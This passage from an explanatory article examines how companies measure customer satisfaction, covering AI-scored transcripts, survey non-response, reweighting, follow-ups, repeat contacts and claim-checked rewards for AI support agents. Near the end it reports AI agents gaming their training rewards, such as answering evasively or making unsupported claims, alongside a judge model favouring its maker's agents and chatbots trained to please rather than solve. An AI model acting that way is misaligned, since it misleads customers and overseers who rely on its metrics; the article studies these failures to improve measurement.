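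(537 × 3.62 + 8,343 × 2.91) ÷ 8,880 = about 2.95

On these figures, the rated contacts overstate average satisfaction by about 0.67 points. Some of that gap may come from differences between channels, because at least 432 of the rated contacts were chats, while the unrated ones included phone calls.

A bigger difficulty is that the silent customers left no ratings to check the 2.91 against. If they were as satisfied as the others but wrote more tersely, and the model scored terse customers 0.71 points too low, Hong and Potteiger would have got the same results. They accept that the size of the gap is uncertain but consider its direction secure. They are probably right about the direction, but it also depends on the model.

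*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) sets out what a company would have to assume to rely on a model's scores of the transcripts. With ratings from 537 of 8,880 contacts and no assumptions, the true average could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.9. Even inaccurate scores can narrow that range, provided that, among customers who would give the same rating, the model's score does not depend on whether they answered the survey.

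A company's own data cannot show whether this assumption holds, and the estimated bias depends heavily on it. In the Samsung example, the estimate falls from about 29 points to about 12 if the network wrongly flagged satisfied customers twice as often when they gave no rating.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, all of which had customer ratings. They hid some of the ratings and used the model's scores to work out a range for the average rating. The range was 0.23 points wide on average, against 2.05 without the scores, and its midpoint was typically within 0.06 points of the true average. Asking the model yes-or-no questions about whether the customer's issue was resolved gave the narrowest ranges. Asking it to imitate a particular customer helped less, because a customer's personality may affect both the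 score and the decision to answer the survey.

These results are encouraging, but the ratings came from outside annotators, and language models playing customers decided which ones to hide. Real customers may stay silent for reasons that no model imitates. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on AI-generated consumer panels, illustrates the risk. It simulated people whose decision to answer depended on the answer itself, and the 95% confidence intervals for its corrected estimates missed the true value in all 1,000 runs, even when the researchers had set up the rest of the correction properly.

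### Other tests against real ratings

A larger study from Dimension Labs, *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used a newer model, GPT-5.4, on the fundraising platform's conversations. The model's predictions had a lower correlation with customers' ratings, at 0.47. They agreed with customers 91% of the time on whether a contact was good or bad, but 91% of the ratings were a 4 or 5, so always predicting "good" would have done as well.

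The model did much worse at finding unhappy customers. Of the 355 who gave a 1, 2 or 3, it identified 31%, and about half of the customers it flagged had given a 4 or 5. Many of the customers it missed were polite. One customer whose donation had gone through twice described "a definite run around" and gave a 1, but the model had predicted a 4.

The extreme predictions were more reliable. When the model predicted a 1, 86% of customers had given a low rating, compared with about 3% when it predicted a 5. A manager with time to read 20 conversations a week would do well to start with the predicted 1s. This use requires much less accuracy than replacing the survey, because the manager reads each conversation before acting on it.

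Results elsewhere vary widely. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models predicted whether real users of a personalised research tool were satisfied with it, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) found that asking a model directly how satisfied a user was gave worse predictions than using the average rating for everyone. Asking it eight narrower questions, and adjusting the answers to match how each human judge rated conversations, roughly halved the error.

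These failures happen partly because the text may not show how the customer would rate the experience. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes a baseball fan who gives a day at the game a 10, then writes about long queues, expensive parking and a defeat. A model that reads only the comment predicts a 5.

People also have trouble judging customer satisfaction from a transcript. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of human readers compared two conversations and chose which would satisfy the user more, or said they were about the same. The readers agreed with each other only 47% of the time, and language models agreed with a human reader 59% of the time. So even if a vendor's software matches human readers, as the vendor claims, both may misjudge what the customer thought.

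### A score that favours its maker's product

Intercom makes the strongest commercial claim for such software in *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT*, a post on the website for its AI agent, Fin. Clients that use Intercom's survey send it after 39% of conversations, and 21% of those customers answer, so only 8% of conversations get a rating. Intercom's AI score covers resolution, the customer's sentiment and the quality of service.

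Intercom compared AI scores with CSAT at 53 clients. For conversations with human agents, the AI score was 10% lower than CSAT. Rated conversations also had AI scores 13% higher than unrated ones, which fits Hong and Potteiger's finding that happier customers are more likely to answer surveys. For conversations with Fin, however, the AI score was higher than CSAT. Intercom suggests that customers are biased against bots, and cites a study in which people were less satisfied with a chatbot than with a human agent whether the outcome was good or bad.

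That may be right, but the model could also be scoring polished, machine-written replies too highly, as it did in the 23 chats above. Intercom has an obvious interest in the first explanation because it sells Fin. In its main check on the score, experienced support agents reviewed 2,000 conversations, and the AI score matched their judgments well, with an F-score of 0.8 (a measure that counts both false alarms and missed cases, where 1 is perfect). This doesn't show which explanation is right, because it compares the software with Intercom's staff, not with customers or with what happened to their problems afterwards.

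Intercom says it later extended the score to short conversations with little context (*CX Score is now more actionable than ever*, 2025). This increases coverage by adding the conversations that give the model the least information. Hong and Potteiger's model could leave such contacts unscored.

### Satisfied customers whose task had failed

Researchers need to know which problems the agent solved to test whether predicted satisfaction is related to resolution. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) of Amazon tested 25 versions of AI agents with simulated retail and airline customers, so that software could check the company's database to see whether the agent had done what the customer needed.

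Three people rated customer satisfaction in 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcome. Language models predicted these ratings with a correlation of up to 0.85, which is excellent by the usual standard and about as high as the correlation between the raters. But in 23 of the 40 conversations rated as satisfying, the customer's task had failed. That failure rate (57.5%) is almost the same as the rate in the whole sample (57.3%), so a satisfied rating was no evidence of success.

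With only 40 conversations, the true share could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The raters were also reading about someone else's flight, and a real traveller would eventually find out that the booking had not changed. The result therefore applies best to ratings that customers give before they can see the outcome, which is when most companies ask for them.

Bodhwani and colleagues got better results from a model that was given the customer's goal and every action the agent had taken in the company's systems. They instructed it to judge whether the agent had followed policy and completed the task. In a larger set of conversations, 40% had failed, but only 20% of those the model approved had. The model also ranked the 25 agents in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.94.

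It was much less reliable for close decisions. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for larger differences. A company choosing between two versions of its own AI agent will usually face a close decision. The choice of judge model can also affect the result. A judge from Anthropic favoured Anthropic's agents by 0.75 points more on a seven-point scale than a judge from OpenAI did.

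Seeing the agent's actions helps when the company's systems contain the answer, as they do for a flight booking or a refund. On the broadband call, those systems would have shown only that the router restarted and the connection came back.

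## How can the biases be reduced?

Each bias in a satisfaction score has its own cause, so no single remedy removes them all. For example, calling customers who ignored the survey reveals how they felt about the interaction, but not whether the agent's diagnosis was right.

| Problem with the score | Remedy | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy customers stay silent | Follow up a random sample of silent customers, or reweight the answers | Customers still cannot judge the diagnosis |
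| Customers answer before they know the outcome | Ask a second question later | Fewer people answer, and some never learn the outcome |
| One rating mixes manner and solution | Ask about each separately | Liking the agent still affects both answers |
| Customers misjudge the solution | Count repeat contacts, or have experts check the work | Some customers give up, and experts can check only a sample |

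### Following up silent customers

An organisation can choose a random sample of the customers who did not respond, try much harder to get their answers, and use those answers to estimate the average rating that all non-respondents would have given.

Suppose a company handles 10,000 contacts a month, and 1,000 customers answer its survey with an average rating of 4.3. It picks 200 of the 9,000 silent customers at random, offers them a small payment and keeps trying until 180 have answered. Their average is 3.6. Because the company chose them at random, they can stand in for all 9,000:

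average for everyone = (0.1 × 4.3) + (0.9 × 3.6) = 3.67

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the original survey. But the original survey's estimate was about 0.63 points too high, so the extra random error is well worth accepting.

Nearly everyone in the small follow-up sample must answer, or the same problem returns. Before the follow-up, the company knew nothing about 90% of its customers, so the best and worst cases for the average were 3.6 points apart on a five-point scale. If 90% of the sample answers, only about 9% of customers remain unrepresented, and the gap falls to about 0.36 points, plus random error. If only 20 of the 200 had answered, the company would have learned very little.

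*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) shows that a follow-up survey of people who did not reply to the first one can get a high response rate. A postal survey of nurses in California and Pennsylvania had response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers then drew a random sample of 1,300 nurses who had not replied, sent them a shorter questionnaire with a financial incentive, and got answers from 91%.

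The nurses who did not answer at first differed demographically from those who did, but held similar opinions. In California, 10.6% of them were men, compared with 6.0% of those who answered at first, and 15.8% were Filipino, compared with 10.0%. Yet both groups gave their hospitals the same average rating, 2.18 on a four-point scale. The two groups in Pennsylvania also matched, at 2.33. The hospital ratings therefore did not need to be adjusted for sex or national origin.

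The follow-up therefore did not improve the hospital ratings. In California, it raised their typical error from 0.006 to 0.027 points, because the combined estimate depended heavily on a few hundred people. That increase is small, and the follow-up was still worthwhile because it showed that the ratings were sound, which a company cannot know about its own ratings beforehand. *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey has limited the cost of follow-up by telephoning only a random subsample of people who had not responded.

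A company should use the same wording and, if possible, the same medium for the follow-up, because people tend to give more positive answers to questions they hear than to questions they read. Even a perfect follow-up would not correct the broadband customer's score of 5 if it reached her before the connection failed again.

### Reweighting the answers

Reweighting, which LinkedIn used, is cheaper because it needs only the ratings a company already has.

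Suppose a company handles 1,000 simple contacts and 1,000 that an agent escalated to a specialist. Customers with simple contacts answer 20% of the time and give an average of 4.5, while those with escalated contacts answer 5% of the time and give 2.5. The company receives 200 ratings from the simple contacts and only 50 from the escalated ones:

raw average = (200 × 4.5 + 50 × 2.5) ÷ 250 = 4.1

Each rating of a simple contact represents five contacts, and each rating of an escalated one represents 20:

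weighted average = (200 × 5 × 4.5 + 50 × 20 × 2.5) ÷ 2,000 = 3.5

The weighted average is right only if, within each group, silent customers were as satisfied as those who answered. If the silent customers with escalated contacts would have given an average of 2.0, the true average for all escalated contacts is (0.05 × 2.5) + (0.95 × 2.0), or about 2.03, and the average for the whole service is about 3.26. Reweighting would then have removed 0.6 points of bias and left 0.24. The company could not detect the remaining bias from its ratings alone and would have to follow up with silent customers to find it.

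Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It means that, among customers with the same recorded data, whether a customer answers is unrelated to how satisfied they are.

Yildiz, Safyan and Harper of Google show in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) that correction can be difficult even when the assumption holds. They simulated tests of two product versions that users liked equally. About 15% of users answered the survey for one version and 9% for the other, and the difference in who answered created a false gap of about 7 percentage points in satisfaction.

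They then gave several methods the exact factors that determined both satisfaction and the decision to answer. Weighting people by their estimated chance of answering still left a false gap of 5.7 points on average. A method that predicted the answers of people who didn't respond removed nearly all the bias on average, but its typical error in a single test of 10,000 users was still 6.1 points. The best method had a typical error of 2.9 points. When the researchers supplied only distorted versions of the factors, the prediction method's typical error rose to 10 points, which was worse than making no correction.

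A support company should therefore base its groups on whether an agent escalated the contact, how often the customer had to explain the problem and whether the customer had called before, since these are probably more closely related to satisfaction than age or sex. It should also keep agents from assigning contacts to groups, since a team could raise its weighted score by recording difficult contacts as simple ones.

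### Asking again when the outcome is known

The broadband company could send a text message the next morning asking, "Has your connection dropped since your call?" This is easier to answer accurately than a question about satisfaction, and it asks about something the customer has had a chance to observe.

Sending the question after the event that reveals the outcome, such as the next bill or the date a refund is due, makes more sense than sending it a fixed number of days after every contact. Where the outcome would take years to emerge, as with pension advice, an expert has to check the work instead.

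Developers who use ratings to train an AI agent may not want to wait even a few days for each one. Liang and colleagues tried simulating the outcome instead. They trained the two shopping chatbots whose ratings diverged in their experiment on feedback from a language model playing the customer. One chatbot's simulated customer judged the conversation immediately, while the other's first chose a product and found out whether it met the stated need.

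Real people made much better decisions with the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes than with the one trained on immediate judgments. The researchers scored each decision as −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with cheaper ones scoring higher. The average score was 0.43 with the first chatbot and −0.16 with the second, whose users would have done better on average by buying nothing. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 23% with the first and 64% with the second.

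This works when the simulation contains the relevant facts. The shop's product list recorded whether a television had the resolution a customer wanted. But a simulation of the broadband call could wrongly show that restarting the router had fixed the fault, and the training would then reward the wrong diagnosis. A company could make the simulation more realistic by using records of what happened after similar calls, including later visits by engineers.

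### Asking separately about manner and solution

Asking customers separately about the agent's manner and whether their problem was solved helps a manager decide what to do next. If an agent's customers feel well treated but their problems remain unsolved, someone should check the agent's diagnoses. If they feel badly treated but their problems are solved, the agent probably needs coaching in how to talk to people.

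It is better to ask about the agent's manner when the contact closes and about the solution later. Wirtz (2001), in *Improving the measurement of customer satisfaction*, found that ratings of separate aspects of a service showed less of a halo effect when customers gave them straight after the service than when they gave them later. A customer who answers both questions a week later may remember little more than whether the contact went well.

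*Halo in customer satisfaction measures* (Wirtz, 2003) reports that the halo effect is particularly strong for services with many credence qualities, so it distorts answers most where a separate answer about the solution would be most useful. In the experiment, the effect was weaker when people believed their ratings were meant to improve the service rather than evaluate it, and also when they rated more aspects of the service. A survey that begins "Help us improve" may therefore get more informative answers than one that begins "Rate your agent", though customers may not believe that this is the purpose if the agent has just mentioned a bonus.

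More questions may also put people off answering. Two short surveys with one question each are probably a reasonable compromise.

### Counting repeat contacts

Repeat contact avoids some of these difficulties because it depends on what customers do. The company can count it for every contact, including those where the customer ignored the survey, and a customer whose connection is still broken has reason to call again even if the agent was friendly.

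The repeat-contact rate misses customers who give up, so it can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose two agents, Asha and Ben, each handle 100 contacts. Asha leaves 20 problems unsolved, and 15 of those customers ring again. Ben leaves 40 unsolved, but only 10 of those customers ring again, because the other 30 give up or move to another provider. Ben's repeat-contact rate is 10% and Asha's is 15%, so Ben ranks above Asha even though he left twice as many problems unsolved.

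Following up with customers who did not return would reveal the difference between Asha and Ben. Five of Asha's 85 still have the problem, or about 6%, compared with 30 of Ben's 90, or 33%. If a manager called a random 30 of these customers for each agent and all of them answered, about two of Asha's and ten of Ben's would say they still had the problem.

The comparison between agents is fair only if they get similar customers. Many phone systems give the next caller in a queue to whichever agent becomes free, which makes the assignment close to random. Over many calls, agents who serve the same queue at the same times should get the same mix of easy and hard problems. If an agent's customers say more often than her colleagues' customers that their problem was solved, but call back just as often, she may be better at convincing people that their problems are solved than at solving them.

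Random assignment can also help a company estimate how much solving a customer's problem reduces repeat contact. Comparing customers who said their problem was solved with those who said it was not can mislead. Hard problems are less likely to be solved and more likely to lead to further calls, which exaggerates the benefit of a solution. Some customers also wrongly report that their problem was solved, which puts some unsolved cases in the solved group and makes the benefit look smaller.

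Suppose a company uses earlier months' results to divide the agents on one queue into a stronger and a weaker half. This month, 80% of the stronger half's customers say that their problem was solved, and 24% return. For the weaker half, the figures are 70% and 29%. The method compares the two halves:

effect of a solution = (24% − 29%) ÷ (80% − 70%) = −0.5

On this estimate, solving a problem lowers the chance of a repeat contact by 50 percentage points. A simple comparison in the same data might show a difference of only 26 points, with 20% of customers who reported a solution making a repeat contact, compared with 46% of those who did not report one.

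The larger estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the stronger agents reduce repeat contact only by solving more problems. If they also persuade customers not to ring back, it overstates the effect. Mistaken survey answers can also inflate it by making the gap in problems solved between the two halves look smaller than it is. If the stronger half really solved 12.5 points more problems, rather than 10, the effect would be 40 points.

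Huang and Sudhir (2022), in *Good customer service is worth much more than you think*, report that standard methods systematically underestimate the value of a good contact. Their study, prompted by a question from American Express, examined customer loyalty, not repeat contact. Their paper, *The Causal Effect of Service Satisfaction on Customer Loyalty*, explains that the usual analysis has errors in both directions. For example, asking about satisfaction and loyalty in the same survey makes the link between them look too strong, while other errors make it look too weak. Firms can apply the paper's method for correcting these errors to surveys they already run.

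### Checking an AI agent's claims

A company can also reward an AI agent for making statements that match the company's records, instead of for pleasing customers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (November 2026), by researchers at the technology company T-Tech, describes an AI agent that answers questions about a bank's referral bonuses, such as when a payment is due.

During training, a language model checks the factual claims in each reply against the documents and customer records that the agent had looked up. This gives a precision score, p, for how well the evidence supports the reply. A second score, c, shows how much of the useful information in a human operator's past reply the agent included. Only operator claims that the researchers could verify count, because about a quarter of the 8,680 claims they checked lacked full support in the sources available to the agent.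 The main part of the reward is:

reward = p × (0.3 + 0.7 × c)

A fully supported reply that covers half of the operator's verified information earns 0.65. A reply that covers all of it but has a precision score of only 0.6 earns 0.6. The full reward also includes a bonus for looking up the relevant documents and penalties for breaking service rules or missing what the customer needed.

For eight days, T-Tech tested the agent against its older bot, which followed fixed scripts, by randomly assigning customers to one or the other. Each handled about 17,500 conversations.

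| | Older bot | New AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Expert reviewers found an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average customer rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The rise in closures alone would be weak evidence that the new agent helped more people, because a bot can close more contacts by making it hard to reach a person. Repeat contacts and errors also fell, which makes it much more likely that the agent did help more people. Customer ratings were slightly lower for the new agent, though the difference could be due to chance, so a company that judged the two systems by CSAT would have seen no reason to switch.

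The new agent may have delayed some repeat contacts rather than prevented them. Between the second and fifth days, another 10.9% of its contacts led to a return, compared with 8.6% of the older bot's. This narrowed the gap in repeat contact from 5.2 points to 2.9.

The fall in errors also reflected an improvement in relevance more than in truthfulness. The older bot took an action unrelated to the customer's needs in 17.1% of the reviewed conversations, compared with 1.5% for the new agent. Irrelevant advice rose slightly, from 4.4% to 6.6%, though that could be chance. T-Tech had also replaced the whole system, including its documents and tools, so the test does not isolate the effect of the reward.

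An earlier nine-day trial gives better evidence about the reward because it compared agents built on the same language model. One was trained to imitate conversations written by a stronger AI model, and another was trained with the claim-based reward. Experts reviewed 800 conversations from each and found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the first agent's answers and 0.6% of the second's. The rates of critical errors were 3.1% and 0.9%.

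The same trial included a version whose reward also favoured replies that resembled model answers in structure, detail and tone. In separate tests, a language model that the researchers had checked against human preferences compared this version's replies with those of the agent that T-Tech eventually chose. This version won 74.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. With real customers, however, it closed 78.6% of contacts without a human, compared with 84.4% for the chosen agent, and experts found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% of the chosen agent's.

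Claim checking can confirm that a reply agrees with the company's records, but not that the records are right or complete, so it would not have caught the mistake on the broadband call.

### When the corrections become targets

Any of these measures can become misleading once pay or training depends on it. An agent judged on repeat contacts within 48 hours can tell every customer to "allow five working days" before calling again. If 30 of 100 customers would have called back within two days and 20 of them follow this advice, the repeat-contact rate falls from 30% to 10% even though no more problems were solved. A company can similarly reduce repeat contacts on a larger scale by hiding its phone number.

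Paying agents for each case they close rewards them for keeping problems that need a specialist. If a company instead pays them when customers answer "yes" to a question about whether their problem is solved, agents may start asking customers for a yes, much as car salespeople ask for 10s. Delaying the survey gives agents time to call customers and offer a small credit just before it arrives.

T-Tech saw similar shortcuts while developing its reward. When the researchers rewarded the agent only for accurate claims, it tended to answer evasively and addressed the customer's need in 61.8% of test cases. When they rewarded it only for covering the operators' information, that figure rose to 86.8%, but a language model judge flagged 76.7% of the answers for unsupported claims or broken rules. Other early versions almost stopped consulting the company's documents.

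Combining the two scores helped but did not remove the conflict between them. The final agent addressed the customer's need in 71.5% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for the agent trained by imitation. A company that later rewarded the final agent more heavily for accuracy could easily lower the 71.5% figure again.

Pairing measures helps when agents cannot easily cheat both in the same way. An agent who refuses to transfer difficult cases will close more contacts but should have more repeat contacts. An agent who discourages customers from calling back will have fewer repeat contacts, but a random follow-up of customers who did not return will reveal more unsolved problems.

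Expert review is harder to manipulate if someone other than those being reviewed selects the contacts at random after they have ended. T-Tech's reviewers did not know which system had handled a conversation, and the company counted an error only when at least three of five reviewers chose the same category. Reviewing every contact this way costs too much, and small samples are imprecise. With 50 reviewed contacts and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. A sample of that size can reveal an agent who is wrong a third of the time but is too small to rank two good agents.
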